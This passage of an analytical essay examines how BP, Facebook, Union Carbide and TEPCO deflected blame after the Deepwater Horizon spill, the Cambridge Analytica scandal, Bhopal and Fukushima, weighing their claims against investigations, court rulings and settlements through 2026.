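The first figure apparently came from BP, with no supporting documents. The second came from a one-page note by a scientist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He had watched oil leaving the end of the riser, the pipe that had connected the well to the rig. He assumed an opening 40 centimetres wide, a speed of 15 centimetres a second and a mixture that was half oil and half gas. Those assumptions give roughly 10,000 barrels of mixture a day, including 5,000 of oil.

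He said the speed could have been anywhere from 7 to 30 centimetres a second, and the top of that range would have doubled his estimate. He also left out a second leak, at a kink in the riser. He called the estimate very rough and had sent it to warn officials that 1,000 barrels was several times too low, but they kept his number for a month.

Outsiders were already producing higher figures. John Amos of SkyTruth, a group that studies satellite images, estimated 5,000 to 20,000 barrels a day on 27 April. Four days later the oceanographer Ian MacDonald calculated 26,500 from a Coast Guard map of the slick. Both had to infer the oil's thickness from its appearance on the surface, which is unreliable for a large spill. BP and the government could therefore dismiss the estimates fairly easily.

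That became harder on 12 May, when BP released a 30-second video of the broken riser. Within a day, three scientists had used it to estimate the total flow of oil and gas:

- Timothy Crone, a marine geophysicist, compared changes in brightness at two points in the plume to work out how fast it was moving. He estimated 50,000 to 100,000 barrels a day.
- Steven Wereley, a mechanical engineer, used a computer program to track individual billows from frame to frame. He estimated about 72,000, give or take 20 percent.
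- Eugene Chiang, an astrophysicist, worked from the angle of the plume and the rate at which oil rises through seawater. He estimated 20,000 to 100,000.

If half of the flow was oil, even Chiang's lowest estimate was twice the official one. BP told National Public Radio that there was "no way to estimate the flow coming out of the pipe accurately". Five days later, BP released video of the second leak. Wereley added that leak to his calculation and told Congress that about 50,000 barrels of oil were escaping each day.

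BP had higher estimates than the public figure of 5,000 barrels a day. On 4 May its officials told members of Congress in a briefing that the flow might reach 60,000 barrels a day, with a middle estimate of 40,000. A company document that investigators obtained that month gave an expected range of 5,000 to 40,000. These were planning estimates rather than measurements, so they don't prove that BP knew the true rate. But given these estimates, it is hard to see why BP was content to leave the public figure at 5,000, unless it was because federal penalties rise with every barrel spilled.

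BP had also asked the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution on 1 May for diagnostic work that would have included measuring the flow. It then cancelled the work, saying it needed to concentrate on containing the leak, which may have been a sensible priority. But when Woods Hole finally took sonar and acoustic measurements on 31 May, it estimated the flow at 59,200 barrels of oil a day, very close to the government's eventual estimate.

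Some of the delay was the government's fault. Its new group of experts included Wereley, but the 27 May estimate gave only the lower end of what the video team thought possible. Officials didn't publish several members' upper estimates, which exceeded 50,000 barrels a day. The upper end of the June estimate was accurate because a team under the energy secretary, Steven Chu, had BP fit a pressure sensor above the well.

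By the autumn, independent scientists and the government agreed on a total of roughly 5 million barrels, of which about 4.2 million had entered the Gulf. A federal court later used a lower figure, about 3.2 million, to calculate BP's penalty.

The low figures may not have slowed the clean-up. Officials insisted that they had prepared for a worst case all along, and the commission's staff found no proof otherwise. The staff did think the figures might have hindered attempts to plug the well. The officials never told the public what the worst case was, and the staff heard that the White House budget office had refused NOAA's request to publish its worst-case models.

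Like BP, the White House made the spill sound smaller than it was. In August, its energy adviser, Carol Browner, announced that more than three-quarters of the oil was "gone", but the government's own tally didn't support this. The government classed 26 percent of the oil as remaining, and another 24 percent had only broken up into droplets and could still have been in the water.

### BP's eight findings

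BP published its own investigation on 8 September 2010. A team under its head of safety, Mark Bly, had studied the accident with help from more than 50 specialists. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) sets out eight findings, which follow the gas from the bottom of the well to the rig:

1. Cement around the steel pipe at the bottom of the well failed to keep out oil and gas.
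2. So did the cement and the valve inside the bottom of the pipe.
3. Transocean's crew and BP's supervisors accepted a pressure test that the well had in fact failed.
4. The crew didn't notice oil and gas entering the well until it had passed the blowout preventer, although signs were visible in the data about 40 minutes before they acted.
5. The crew's first attempts to regain control did not work.
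6. The crew sent the flow through a separator that released gas onto the rig, when they could have sent it overboard.
7. The rig's fire and gas system didn't prevent ignition, and the ventilation probably drew gas into the engine rooms.
8. The blowout preventer didn't seal the well in an emergency. One of its two control units had a faulty valve and the other had weak batteries.

The team concluded that no single action had caused the accident and that "multiple companies, work teams and circumstances were involved". This was more careful than Hayward's position. But in the summary, only the third of the eight findings names anyone from BP. The first two concern Halliburton's cement and the parts fitted around it, and the last five concern Transocean's crew and equipment.

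Some of BP's decisions appear elsewhere in the document. Its timeline records that a cement plan was based on using 21 centralisers, devices that keep the pipe centred in the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. BP had 15 extra centralisers flown to the rig, worried that they were mechanically unsound, and went ahead without them. On the morning of the accident, BP and its contractors followed a BP decision guide and skipped a test of the cement's bond. Neither decision proves what caused the blowout, but a reader who knew about them would see the failed cement as partly BP's responsibility as well as Halliburton's.

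The investigators acknowledged that they hadn't applied legal standards or tried to judge which witnesses were credible, and they suggested that BP might later look at "potential systemic issues" outside their scope. These limits were reasonable for a technical team, but they left out most of the questions about BP's management.

Transocean called the report "self-serving" and accused BP of concealing a "fatally flawed well design" and a series of cost-saving decisions, according to the Miami Herald (2010). Halliburton also denounced the findings.

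### One company or a whole industry

The National Commission released its main conclusions on 5 January 2011. It agreed with BP that the blowout had several causes and that all three companies had made mistakes, but it blamed management for the number of mistakes on one well. It found that better management at the three companies would "almost certainly" have prevented the blowout by helping people recognise the risks and tell each other about them. Regulators had lacked the authority, resources and expertise to step in. The commission called the root causes "systemic" rather than a few "rogue" decisions, meaning that the same thing might well happen again without reform. Snow (2011), in *Panel*, reported these findings and the replies to them.

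William Reilly, a co-chairman of the commission and a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency, said he knew of several oil companies with excellent safety records and had wondered whether BP alone had blundered. But Transocean and Halliburton had also failed, he noted, and both worked for oil companies in almost every ocean. "I reluctantly conclude we have a system-wide problem," he said.

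This conclusion suited BP better than it suited BP's competitors. BP pointed out that the commission had largely adopted its chief counsel's preliminary finding that the spill had multiple causes involving multiple companies. Other oil companies were better off if BP was an exception, because they could then keep drilling as before. Earthjustice's *Commission Blames Entire Oil Industry for Gulf Oil Spill* explains that the environmental law group had always called the disaster "the BP oil spill" but was inclined to stop after reading the findings.

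Rex Tillerson, the chief executive of Exxon Mobil, objected the next day. "I do not agree that this is an industrywide problem," he told reporters, and he said the commission hadn't investigated the entire industry (Baltimore, 2011). The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, complained that the commission was "casting doubt on an entire industry based on its review of a single incident". In *Presidential Commission Fails to Recognize Safety Improvements*, Van Ryan (2011) gave the institute's full case, including its claim that the industry had already adopted many safeguards.

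When the commission published its full report on 11 January, Randall Luthi, who led another trade association, said companies had drilled more than 43,000 wells in the Gulf, 14,000 of them in deep water, without a similar accident (Snow, 2011, *Spill panel*). Luthi had run the federal offshore regulator until January 2009, so he wasn't a neutral judge of the commission's findings.

Tillerson had a point about Reilly's reasoning, because two contractors that fail on one rig may work more carefully for another client. Luthi's count is the right kind of evidence for a claim that something is rare, but it includes only disasters. On 8 March, six weeks before the explosion, a loss of well control at Macondo trapped the drill pipe and forced workers to abandon the lower part of the hole. Luthi would still have counted the well as safe if it had caused no further trouble.

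Better records of such near misses would have shown whether Macondo was unusual, but the commission found that the American Petroleum Institute had opposed changing the incident reporting rule in ways that would have helped identify risks. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* quotes this criticism and the commission's view that the institute was "culturally ill-suited to drive a safety revolution". The institute wrote many of the technical standards that federal rules relied on and also lobbied for the industry. Its role is better evidence of an industry-wide problem than Reilly's inference from two contractors, although it doesn't show that every company was as likely as BP to have a blowout.

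The commission never called for an end to deepwater drilling and said companies could do it safely. Luthi welcomed this position and the finding that the blowout had been avoidable. He argued that if human mistakes had caused the blowout, the industry could correct them and keep drilling.

### The court's percentages

Carl Barbier, a federal judge in New Orleans, had to divide the fault among the companies. During the trial on the causes, which ran from February to April 2013, he dismissed the claims against Cameron and against M-I, another contractor, as Lewis Brisbois' *BP Bears Brunt of Liability for Macondo Spill and Accompanying Statutory Liability* (2014) explains. In September 2014 he assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton.

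Barbier also found that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, and from its wilful misconduct. "BP's conduct was reckless," he wrote, according to Courthouse News, but he called the other two companies merely negligent. BP had "had a hand in most of these failures". Breslow (2014) adds in *Judge* that Barbier criticised the company for "profit-driven decisions". In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *BP grossly negligent in Gulf oil spill, federal judge rules*, BP said that the evidence didn't support the finding and that gross negligence was "a very high bar that was not met in this case". It asked Barbier to amend his findings or hold a new trial. He refused in November, according to a further ruling the following January (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2015).

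The ruling fits BP's written investigation better than it fits Hayward's interviews. BP was right that several companies were at fault, and its two contractors received a third of the blame. But BP received the other two-thirds, which is hard to reconcile with Hayward's claim that this was "not our accident".

Barbier's percentages can't show whether the whole industry was complacent, because he divided all the fault among the companies still on trial, leaving out the regulator and other oil companies. The percentages also don't match what each company had to pay, because BP had agreed in its contract to cover Halliburton against certain claims and Barbier enforced that agreement. Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal judge finds BP E&P negligent in Macondo crude oil spill* reported that Halliburton was pleased with the ruling and considered the case essentially over.

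### Offshore rules after the spill

The federal government temporarily banned deepwater drilling after the blowout and broke up its offshore regulator, the Minerals Management Service. The agency had leased out the seabed, collected the revenue and enforced safety, and critics thought the money had made it lenient with the companies. By late 2011 the Department of the Interior had given the three jobs to three separate bodies. It also required companies to run formal safety management systems and set tougher standards for well control and blowout preventers, with checks by independent third parties. The department issued its main well control rule in 2016, loosened parts of it in 2019 and tightened some of them again in 2023.

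In July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, put leasing and safety back in one agency, the new Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, justifies this partly by stating that reviews had found the root causes of the spill to be mainly "operational failures by companies and operators", not faults in how the old agency was organised.

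Reviews did blame the companies primarily, but the National Commission also blamed weak regulation and called for a new structure to protect safety regulators from political pressure. Burgum left out the Commission's criticism of regulation. Environmentalists had insisted for years that companies caused the spill, and he used the same claim in his order to undo a reform that many of them wanted to keep.

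The merger only partly restores the old arrangement. Revenue collection stays separate, which deals with the most obvious conflict of interest. Under the order, existing safety rules remain in force and the new agency must expand its inspection programme. Stevenson (2026), in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, reports that Democrats and environmentalists still objected, and that people who had investigated the regulator after the spill warned that safety oversight could suffer.

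Three weeks later the department proposed loosening the 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic. The department saw this as a way to cut unnecessary regulation, according to Schuler (2026) in *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*. In 2011 the National Commission had singled out the Arctic as a region where scientists didn't yet know enough about the environment that a spill would damage.

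## Blaming a third party in the Cambridge Analytica and Bhopal cases

Facebook and Union Carbide each blamed someone they said had acted against them, whereas BP blamed contractors it had chosen and paid. Facebook accused an academic of breaking its rules, and Union Carbide accused a worker of deliberately ruining a tank of chemicals.

Blaming a third party is the corporate form of the misuse frame, which AI developers have since used too. A company that says its product worked and someone else broke the rules can admit that the harm was serious and join in condemning it, because it presents itself as one of the victims. The obvious remedy is then to punish the offender and enforce the existing rules. But even if the company is right about the offender, it may share the blame if it made the forbidden use easy.

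### How the app collected the data

The most detailed account of the scheme is *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. Cambridge Analytica belonged to SCL Group, a British firm that worked on elections. Its managers had read research from the University of Cambridge in which psychologists predicted people's personalities from the public Facebook pages they had "liked". The managers wanted to use the method on American voters, and Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the university, agreed to help.

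Kogan also had an old Facebook app. At the time, a developer could collect data from people who installed an app and from their Facebook friends, who had never used it. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end access to friends' data. The limit applied immediately to new apps, but existing apps kept their access for another year. The FTC (2019) wrote that this exemption made Kogan's app "very attractive to Cambridge Analytica".

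In May 2014 Kogan asked Facebook for extended access that would continue after the year was up. Facebook refused because the request would have broken its terms of service, but it left the app running, according to a letter to Parliament from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020). In June Kogan's new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to supply SCL with personality scores. The work went as follows:

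1. During the summer of 2014, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans to answer questions for a few dollars each.
2. The survey asked them to let the app download their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so Kogan and Cambridge Analytica added a promise that the app would not take their names or anything else identifiable. It took their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to their profiles.
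3. The app also took their friends' names, birthdates, genders, cities and page likes.
4. Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train an algorithm that could estimate personality from likes alone. He could then score the friends, who had answered no questions.
5. Kogan's company matched the scores to American voter records by name, date of birth and location, and sent the results to SCL.

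The third step let the app collect data on far more people than took the survey. At most 270,000 Americans authorised the app, but it reached 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook later estimated the worldwide total at up to 87 million people, from about 300,000 users, or roughly 290 people per user. In Britain, Facebook counted 1,040 users and at least a million people whose data the app collected.

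### From "data breach" to "breach of trust"

The *Guardian* reported in December 2015 that Cambridge Analytica was using Facebook data. Facebook removed the app and had the recipients certify that they had deleted the data, but it didn't tell the public. It became a scandal only in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, who had worked for SCL, gave his account to the *Observer* and the *New York Times*. BetaNews' *Facebook suspends Trump campaign's data analytics team, Cambridge Analytica* (2018) repeated a description of the affair as Facebook's "biggest ever data breach".

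Facebook had published its own version on 16 March, just before the newspapers' reports, in *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook* (Grewal, 2018). The company's deputy general counsel wrote that Kogan had obtained the information "in a legitimate way and through the proper channels" and had broken the rules only by passing it on. The next morning he added that the claim of a data breach was "completely false". He wrote that nobody had infiltrated a system or stolen a password, and that "everyone involved gave their consent".

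In computer security, a breach usually means that someone got past a system's protections. Grewal was right that Kogan had not done this. But that meant Facebook had let him in, so the denial shifted attention to Facebook's own design.

The claim about consent was wrong because nobody had asked the users' friends. Grewal's original post mentioned that the app took information about friends whose privacy settings allowed it, but a setting that many people didn't know about is very weak evidence of consent. Even the app's users had agreed based on a false promise, though Facebook may not have known this in March 2018.

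Facebook suspended Wylie's account along with those of Kogan and Cambridge Analytica, as the fact-checking site Snopes confirmed. Facebook had a reason under its rules, because Wylie's company had received some of Kogan's data. But the announcement listed Wylie among the culprits without mentioning that he was the whistleblower who had exposed the scheme.

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder and chief executive, responded differently on 21 March in a post that the business news site Quartz printed in full. He described "a breach of trust between Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Facebook", which kept the company among the victims. But he added that there had also been a breach of trust between Facebook and the people who shared their data with it, conceding that Facebook owed its users protection and had failed to provide it. He also explained that Kogan could get data on tens of millions of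 friends because of "the way our platform worked at the time", a much larger concession than anything in Grewal's post. He didn't admit to breaking any law, and Quartz noted that he didn't apologise.

Zuckerberg also claimed that Facebook had already taken the most important steps against such abuse in 2014. He left out that Kogan had collected the data after Facebook announced those steps, under the exemption for old apps. This makes the reform much less reassuring.

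The apology came on 25 March in full-page newspaper advertisements. Zuckerberg blamed a university researcher's quiz app that had "leaked Facebook data of millions of people", and said he was sorry that Facebook hadn't done more at the time. Morris (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg Asks For Forgiveness With A Full-Page Newspaper Ad*, called this summary "rather mealy-mouthed". By saying "leaked", Zuckerberg put the fault back on the app, although Facebook's own software had given it the friends' data on request.

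### Permissions and the business model

Critics blamed the permissions that Facebook gave developers, and many also blamed its whole business model. The case against the permissions is very strong, partly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had raised the problem years earlier. In the complaint that led to a 2012 order against Facebook, the FTC charged that the company let users limit information to "friends" without adequately warning them that their friends' apps could receive it too. Facebook settled and agreed not to misrepresent the privacy of users' information.

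In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had done much the same thing again (FTC, 2019). According to the FTC, Facebook removed a disclosure about friends' apps from its main privacy page four months after the order became final. Users who chose the strictest sharing settings could still have their data passed on unless they found a separate page and opted out there. The FTC also alleged that Facebook generally didn't screen developers before giving them access, and that it often considered its own financial interest in deciding whether to enforce its rules. Because Facebook settled, no court tested these allegations. The FTC also ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the app's users, but the bankrupt company never answered the complaint.

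Two of the five commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) called Cambridge Analytica's scheme "a small-scale reflection" of Facebook's own tactics. Facebook made money by learning as much as possible about people and selling advertisers the chance to target them, so Chopra expected the violations to continue until that incentive changed. His best evidence was internal documents showing that Facebook would let other developers' apps collect excessive data if they spent more than a certain sum on advertising, and would cut off apps that spent less.

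Those documents are good evidence that money affected how Facebook enforced its rules, but they don't explain Kogan's access, which came from a general exemption and not from buying advertisements. Facebook's business evidently didn't depend on the permission that had caused this scandal, since the company ended most developers' access to friends' data in 2015 and still earned most of its $55.8 billion revenue in 2018 from targeted advertising. Chopra had a stronger complaint that the settlement left the business model almost untouched, although it did require a privacy committee on the board and regular certifications from Zuckerberg.

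### What Cambridge Analytica could do

Some critics also claimed that the stolen or misused data had changed how people voted. The campaign group Free Press, for example, wrote in *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed* that Facebook's lax controls had "enabled the manipulation of voters in the 2016 election". The best evidence on this comes from Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, whose investigators went through 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data.

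In the October 2020 letter, Denham described Cambridge Analytica's methods as mostly ordinary. Its staff built their models with free, widely available software, and she saw no proprietary technology in their work. The models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought may have been an exaggeration. The Facebook likes it held, for instance, came to about 570 data points each for 30 million people. Some employees privately doubted what their bosses were telling the public.

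Denham also rejected the suggestion that Kogan's data had helped the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, because the data he shared with the firm concerned American voters. Cambridge Analytica had done a little work for the group Leave.EU, using the membership records of a political party. Denham suspected that campaigners in the 2016 American election had used some of Kogan's data, but she couldn't tell which data had gone into which advertisements.

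Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected that the letter was limited in scope and that Brexit supporters were misreporting it as a general acquittal. It also insisted that informed critics had never alleged a connection between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns. In UK Parliament hearings, an MP suggested to Denham that documents published later by Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, might undermine some of her conclusions. The letter didn't clear the firm. Denham's office had successfully prosecuted SCL Elections for ignoring an enforcement notice, and the company's director, Alexander Nix, was serving a seven-year ban from running companies. But critics who had presented the firm as a master of mass persuasion had relied heavily on its own sales pitch, which Denham found unreliable.

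No one has shown that the firm's advertisements did nothing, either. Denham had warned two years earlier that nobody might ever know whether the campaigns had influenced people without their knowledge, as quoted in the Society for Computers and Law's *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018). The models' weakness reduces the likely political harm, but it does not excuse how Facebook shared the data. Denham's office fined Facebook £500,000, which Facebook paid in November 2019 after withdrawing an appeal.

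### The lawsuits up to 2026

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, settled most of the lawsuits without a court deciding who was to blame. In 2022 it agreed to pay $725 million to end a class action by users. It had already paid $100 million in the securities regulator's separate case over what it had told investors.

Shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware for failing to stop the privacy violations. They also accused the board of agreeing to the $5 billion federal penalty to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. They originally sought at least $7 billion. The trial began in July 2025 and ended in a settlement after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg appeared. A witness testified that day that there "wasn't any indication" of his personal involvement in the privacy failures, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg,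 Other Officials*. The court approved a $190 million settlement in April 2026, with insurers paying (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026)). The money goes to Meta because the shareholders sued on its behalf.

In August 2026 most American states dropped their Cambridge Analytica claims against Meta in exchange for about $459 million. Kint (2026) points out in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* that the deal also covers future claims based on facts nobody yet knows.

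New Mexico did not join that deal and took Meta to trial in September. Its case was about the company's public statements, so jurors had to judge Facebook's account of the scandal as well as its conduct. They watched recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and found 26 of 29 statements wilfully deceptive. Nine of those were about Facebook's response to Cambridge Analytica, and others were about topics such as hate speech and misinformation (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*).

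The jury counted violations by the size of each statement's likely audience. It assigned 2.1 million violations to each of 11 statements in major news outlets and 1,386,648 to each of 15 made through the company's own channels, for a total of 43,899,720. At the legal maximum of $5,000 per violation, the penalty came to $219.5 billion. In October Judge Francis Mathew cut it to $25 billion, and Meta said it was confident of winning an appeal (Vanian, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico*).

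This is the clearest finding yet that Facebook misled people about the scandal. But the sum is a poor measure of the harm, because it depends on how many people might have seen the statements and covers much more than Cambridge Analytica. Meta had argued for no more than $3.4 billion, according to *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $25 billion* (2026).

### The saboteur at Bhopal

Facebook could name the party it blamed and produce a contract, while Union Carbide had to rely on circumstantial evidence. Investigators agreed that a large quantity of water had entered a tank holding about 41 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and set off a violent reaction, but they disagreed about how the water got in.

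Many blamed workers who had been flushing pipes that evening without first inserting a metal disc to seal off the section. They thought the water had run through connected pipes into the tank. Kalelkar, working for Union Carbide, rejected this theory in his 1988 paper. He argued that the water would have had to get through several closed valves and rise more than ten feet. When investigators drilled into the lowest point of the connecting pipe two months after the leak, they found it dry.

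Kalelkar thought instead that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a water hose in its place. A supervisor recalled finding the gauge missing and a hose running nearby the next morning. Investigators also found altered logs and a sketch that seemed to show a hose connected to a tank. Kalelkar concluded that other workers had discovered the water, tried to get rid of it, and then covered up what they knew.

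This evidence deserves to be taken seriously, especially the engineering objections to the pipe-washing theory. But Union Carbide paid for the investigation, and some witnesses gave their accounts long after the event. Frightened staff may also have altered the logs to hide mistakes. No court has convicted anyone of sabotage, but in 2010 an Indian court convicted seven former managers of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

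Even if Kalelkar was right about the hose, the plant should have been able to limit the consequences. Managers had shut down the refrigeration unit that was supposed to keep the chemical cold and slow any reaction. The scrubber, which was meant to neutralise escaping gas, was on standby. Workers had disconnected the flare tower, which should have burned the gas, to repair a corroded pipe. Firefighters' water jets couldn't reach the top of the stack where the gas was coming out.

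Union Carbide's defenders replied that the scrubber and flare could not have coped with such a large release even in working order. They may well have been right, but this defence has the same problem as Facebook's denial of a data breach. If staff could not have saved the city by switching on the equipment, it was because the plant had nothing that could handle a release of that size.

### Whether the misuse was foreseeable

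A company has a much better case for blaming a third party if it could not reasonably have foreseen the misuse, or if no affordable design would have prevented it. Knife makers, for example, can foresee that some people will use kitchen knives as weapons, but they cannot make a knife that cuts only food. Courts have their own doctrine of foreseeability, but this test is also useful for judging blame outside court.

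Whether a company could have foreseen misuse often depends on how one describes the misuse. Facebook could hardly have predicted that a particular psychologist would sell personality scores to a particular political consultancy. He requested longer access for research, which gave no clear warning of the sale. But Facebook could foresee that some developer would misuse friends' data, and Zuckerberg wrote that it had changed the platform in 2014 "to prevent abusive apps". The broader description is fairer, because Facebook could remove apps' access to friends' data without knowing which developer would misuse it.

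Facebook had also already designed the safer alternative. It could argue that developers needed time to rebuild legitimate apps, such as calendars that showed friends' birthdays. That is a reasonable argument for some delay, but a weaker one for giving every old app another year of access, particularly when the FTC had complained about the same kind of sharing and Facebook was doing so little to check who the developers were.

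At Bhopal, too, the company could have prepared for water entering a tank without predicting sabotage. Union Carbide knew that water reacted dangerously with methyl isocyanate, and three months before the disaster its safety inspectors had warned that contamination could cause a runaway reaction in the tanks at its West Virginia plant. Working refrigeration, smaller tanks and a scrubber large enough for such a reaction would have reduced the danger whether the water entered through sabotage, a careless repair or a leaking valve.

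## Whether the Fukushima disaster was beyond all assumptions

Union Carbide could point to a possible saboteur, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could blame only nature when a tsunami flooded its Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011. It called the wave *soteigai* ("beyond assumptions"), a phrase it used repeatedly, according to a Kyodo news agency report from that month reposted on the blog Library Chronicles (2011). TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, blamed "the violence of nature", as quoted in Facts and Details' *Japanese Government's Handling of the Tsunami and the Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*. In Stone's scheme this is an accidental story, so if people accept it, nobody deserves punishment.

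The defence that the tsunami was *soteigai* ("beyond assumption") depends on confusing two meanings of the word. Kinoshita (2011) explains in *Beyond Our Assumption* that for engineers a *sotei* is a target they choose when designing something. If a bridge designer assumes that no lorry will weigh more than 40 tonnes, a 50-tonne lorry is beyond the assumption but easy to imagine. TEPCO was right that the tsunami exceeded its design target, but many people took *soteigai* to mean that nobody could have imagined such a wave, which is a much stronger claim.

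TEPCO also came close to making the stronger claim outright. In a statement about the tsunami, it argued that, given what experts knew at the time, the earthquake "could not have been foreseen" and the height of the wave was unpredictable. The company's in-house inquiry kept to this position in June 2012. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) conceded that the company's estimate was too low but maintained that it had followed the accepted method, and devoted a chapter to explaining away some higher figures that TEPCO's own staff had obtained.

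### The warnings TEPCO had

The most detailed record of those figures is a Tokyo High Court judgment from June 2025, published by Courts of Japan. The judges ruled for TEPCO's former directors, so they had no reason to exaggerate the warnings. The main heights, all measured from the plant's reference sea level, were:

| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 5.7 metres | The highest tsunami TEPCO planned for, revised to 6.1 metres in 2009 |
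| 10 metres | The ground under reactors 1 to 4 |
| 15.7 metres | The highest point the water reached in TEPCO's 2008 calculation |
| 14 to 15 metres | The level the water reached around most of the main buildings in 2011, from TEPCO's *Result of the investigation on Tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* |

TEPCO had lowered the site to make deliveries from the port easier, according to the American Nuclear Society. Any tsunami that rose more than about a metre above the 10-metre-high ground could have knocked out all the power that kept the reactors cool, because the electrical equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements.

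The 5.7-metre figure came from a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published in February 2002. Seventeen of the 29 members of the committee that developed it worked for power companies or related firms. The High Court saw no sign of bias in their discussions, and American regulators thought highly of the method. But it did not include any earthquake along the deep-sea trench off Fukushima, where historians had no record of one.

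Five months later a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published an assessment that did. Its seismologists thought a tsunami earthquake, which raises a far bigger wave than its shaking would suggest, could happen anywhere along the trench. They counted three in the previous 400 years, an average of 0.225 per 30 years. If such earthquakes strike at random, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 1 − e^(−0.225), or about 20 percent. They put the 30-year chance for any particular stretch of the trench, such as the one off Fukushima, at about 6 percent.

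The nuclear regulator reacted quickly, asking TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate what such an earthquake would do to Fukushima Daiichi. A TEPCO engineer resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator settled for a promise that the company would consider the assessment in its long-term research.

TEPCO did the calculation only in 2008, after new safety guidelines required it to review its plants. On 10 June that year, its engineers told Sakae Muto, a senior executive in the nuclear division, that the water could reach 15.7 metres. The figure astonished Muto and staff from other departments. The engineers thought they would need a 10-metre wall on top of the 10-metre-high ground, or a lower wall with an offshore breakwater. Muto asked for more information. That summer he stopped the planning and decided to have the civil engineers' society study the question, which his staff expected to take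 about three years. In its interim accident report of December 2011, TEPCO dismissed the 2008 calculation as based on "hypothetical assumptions".

Japan Atomic Power, which ran a nuclear plant farther down the coast, agreed to TEPCO's plan after one of its own staff had asked whether such a delay was acceptable. But by September 2009 it had raised an earth bank and fitted flood doors at its plant. In February 2009 a TEPCO manager mentioned at a meeting with the chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, but nobody asked why they thought so. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

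The record rules out the claim that nobody had imagined a wave this high. The 2008 warning gave a height to three decimal places and reached an executive who could act on it.

TEPCO still had a reasonable point about the magnitude 9 earthquake. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2011) acknowledged that the government's own seismologists had misjudged the size of the area that would rupture. Those seismologists had also rated their 2002 assessment C, on a scale from A to D, for both the location and the probability of a tsunami earthquake. But to protect the plant, TEPCO needed only to consider that some tsunami might rise above 10 metres, which it could have done without predicting a magnitude 9 earthquake.

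### Too unlikely to pay for

If TEPCO had imagined the wave, whether it was unreasonable not to spend money on protection against it depends heavily on which probability one uses. In 2004, an analysis that TEPCO commissioned put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year. A second analysis put the chance slightly below 1 in 10,000, but the contractor delivered that analysis only at the end of March 2011. The government's estimate of 6 percent over 30 years is roughly 1 in 500 a year, though that is the chance of an earthquake and not necessarily of a flood. TEPCO's 15.7-metre estimate assumed that the earthquake struck in the worst possible place.

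A Japanese court later counted 13.321 trillion yen in losses to TEPCO from the accident. Multiplying that sum by each probability gives the average yearly loss that a perfect defence would prevent:

- At 1 in 100,000, about 133 million yen.
- At 1 in 10,000, about 1.3 billion yen.
- At 1 in 500, about 27 billion yen.

If the defences cost 50 billion yen, an invented figure, they would pay for themselves in about two years at the highest probability and in almost four centuries at the lowest. This calculation understates the case for building because it leaves out everything that money can't replace, but it shows why engineers could disagree in good faith about a sea wall. Seismologists disagreed too. In 2004 the civil engineers' society asked six of them how much weight to give the idea that a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. Their answers averaged 60 percent, but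 two of the six answered only 30 percent.

TEPCO's decision to ask for another study was therefore easier to defend than its claim that the wave was unforeseeable. The decision meant running a known risk for several years while experts argued about its size. How little the company did in the meantime is much harder to justify. It had no protection against water above the plant's 10-metre ground level, and it could have added watertight doors or put spare generators on higher ground without settling the argument about the trench.

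### "Made in Japan"

Japan's parliament appointed a commission to investigate the direct and indirect causes of the accident, as the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of the Fukushima nuclear accident independent investigation commission* sets out. The commission heard 900 hours of testimony from 1,167 people and wrote a 641-page report, according to the campaign group Beyond Nuclear's *Japanese Diet Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission official report published*.

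On 5 July 2012, two weeks after TEPCO's in-house report, the Japanese parliament's independent investigation commission rejected the company's defence. It said the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented" (quoted in Banks, *The Fukushima accident*). It called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. In its main conclusion, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission traced the root causes to organisations and regulation rather than to the competence of any particular person.

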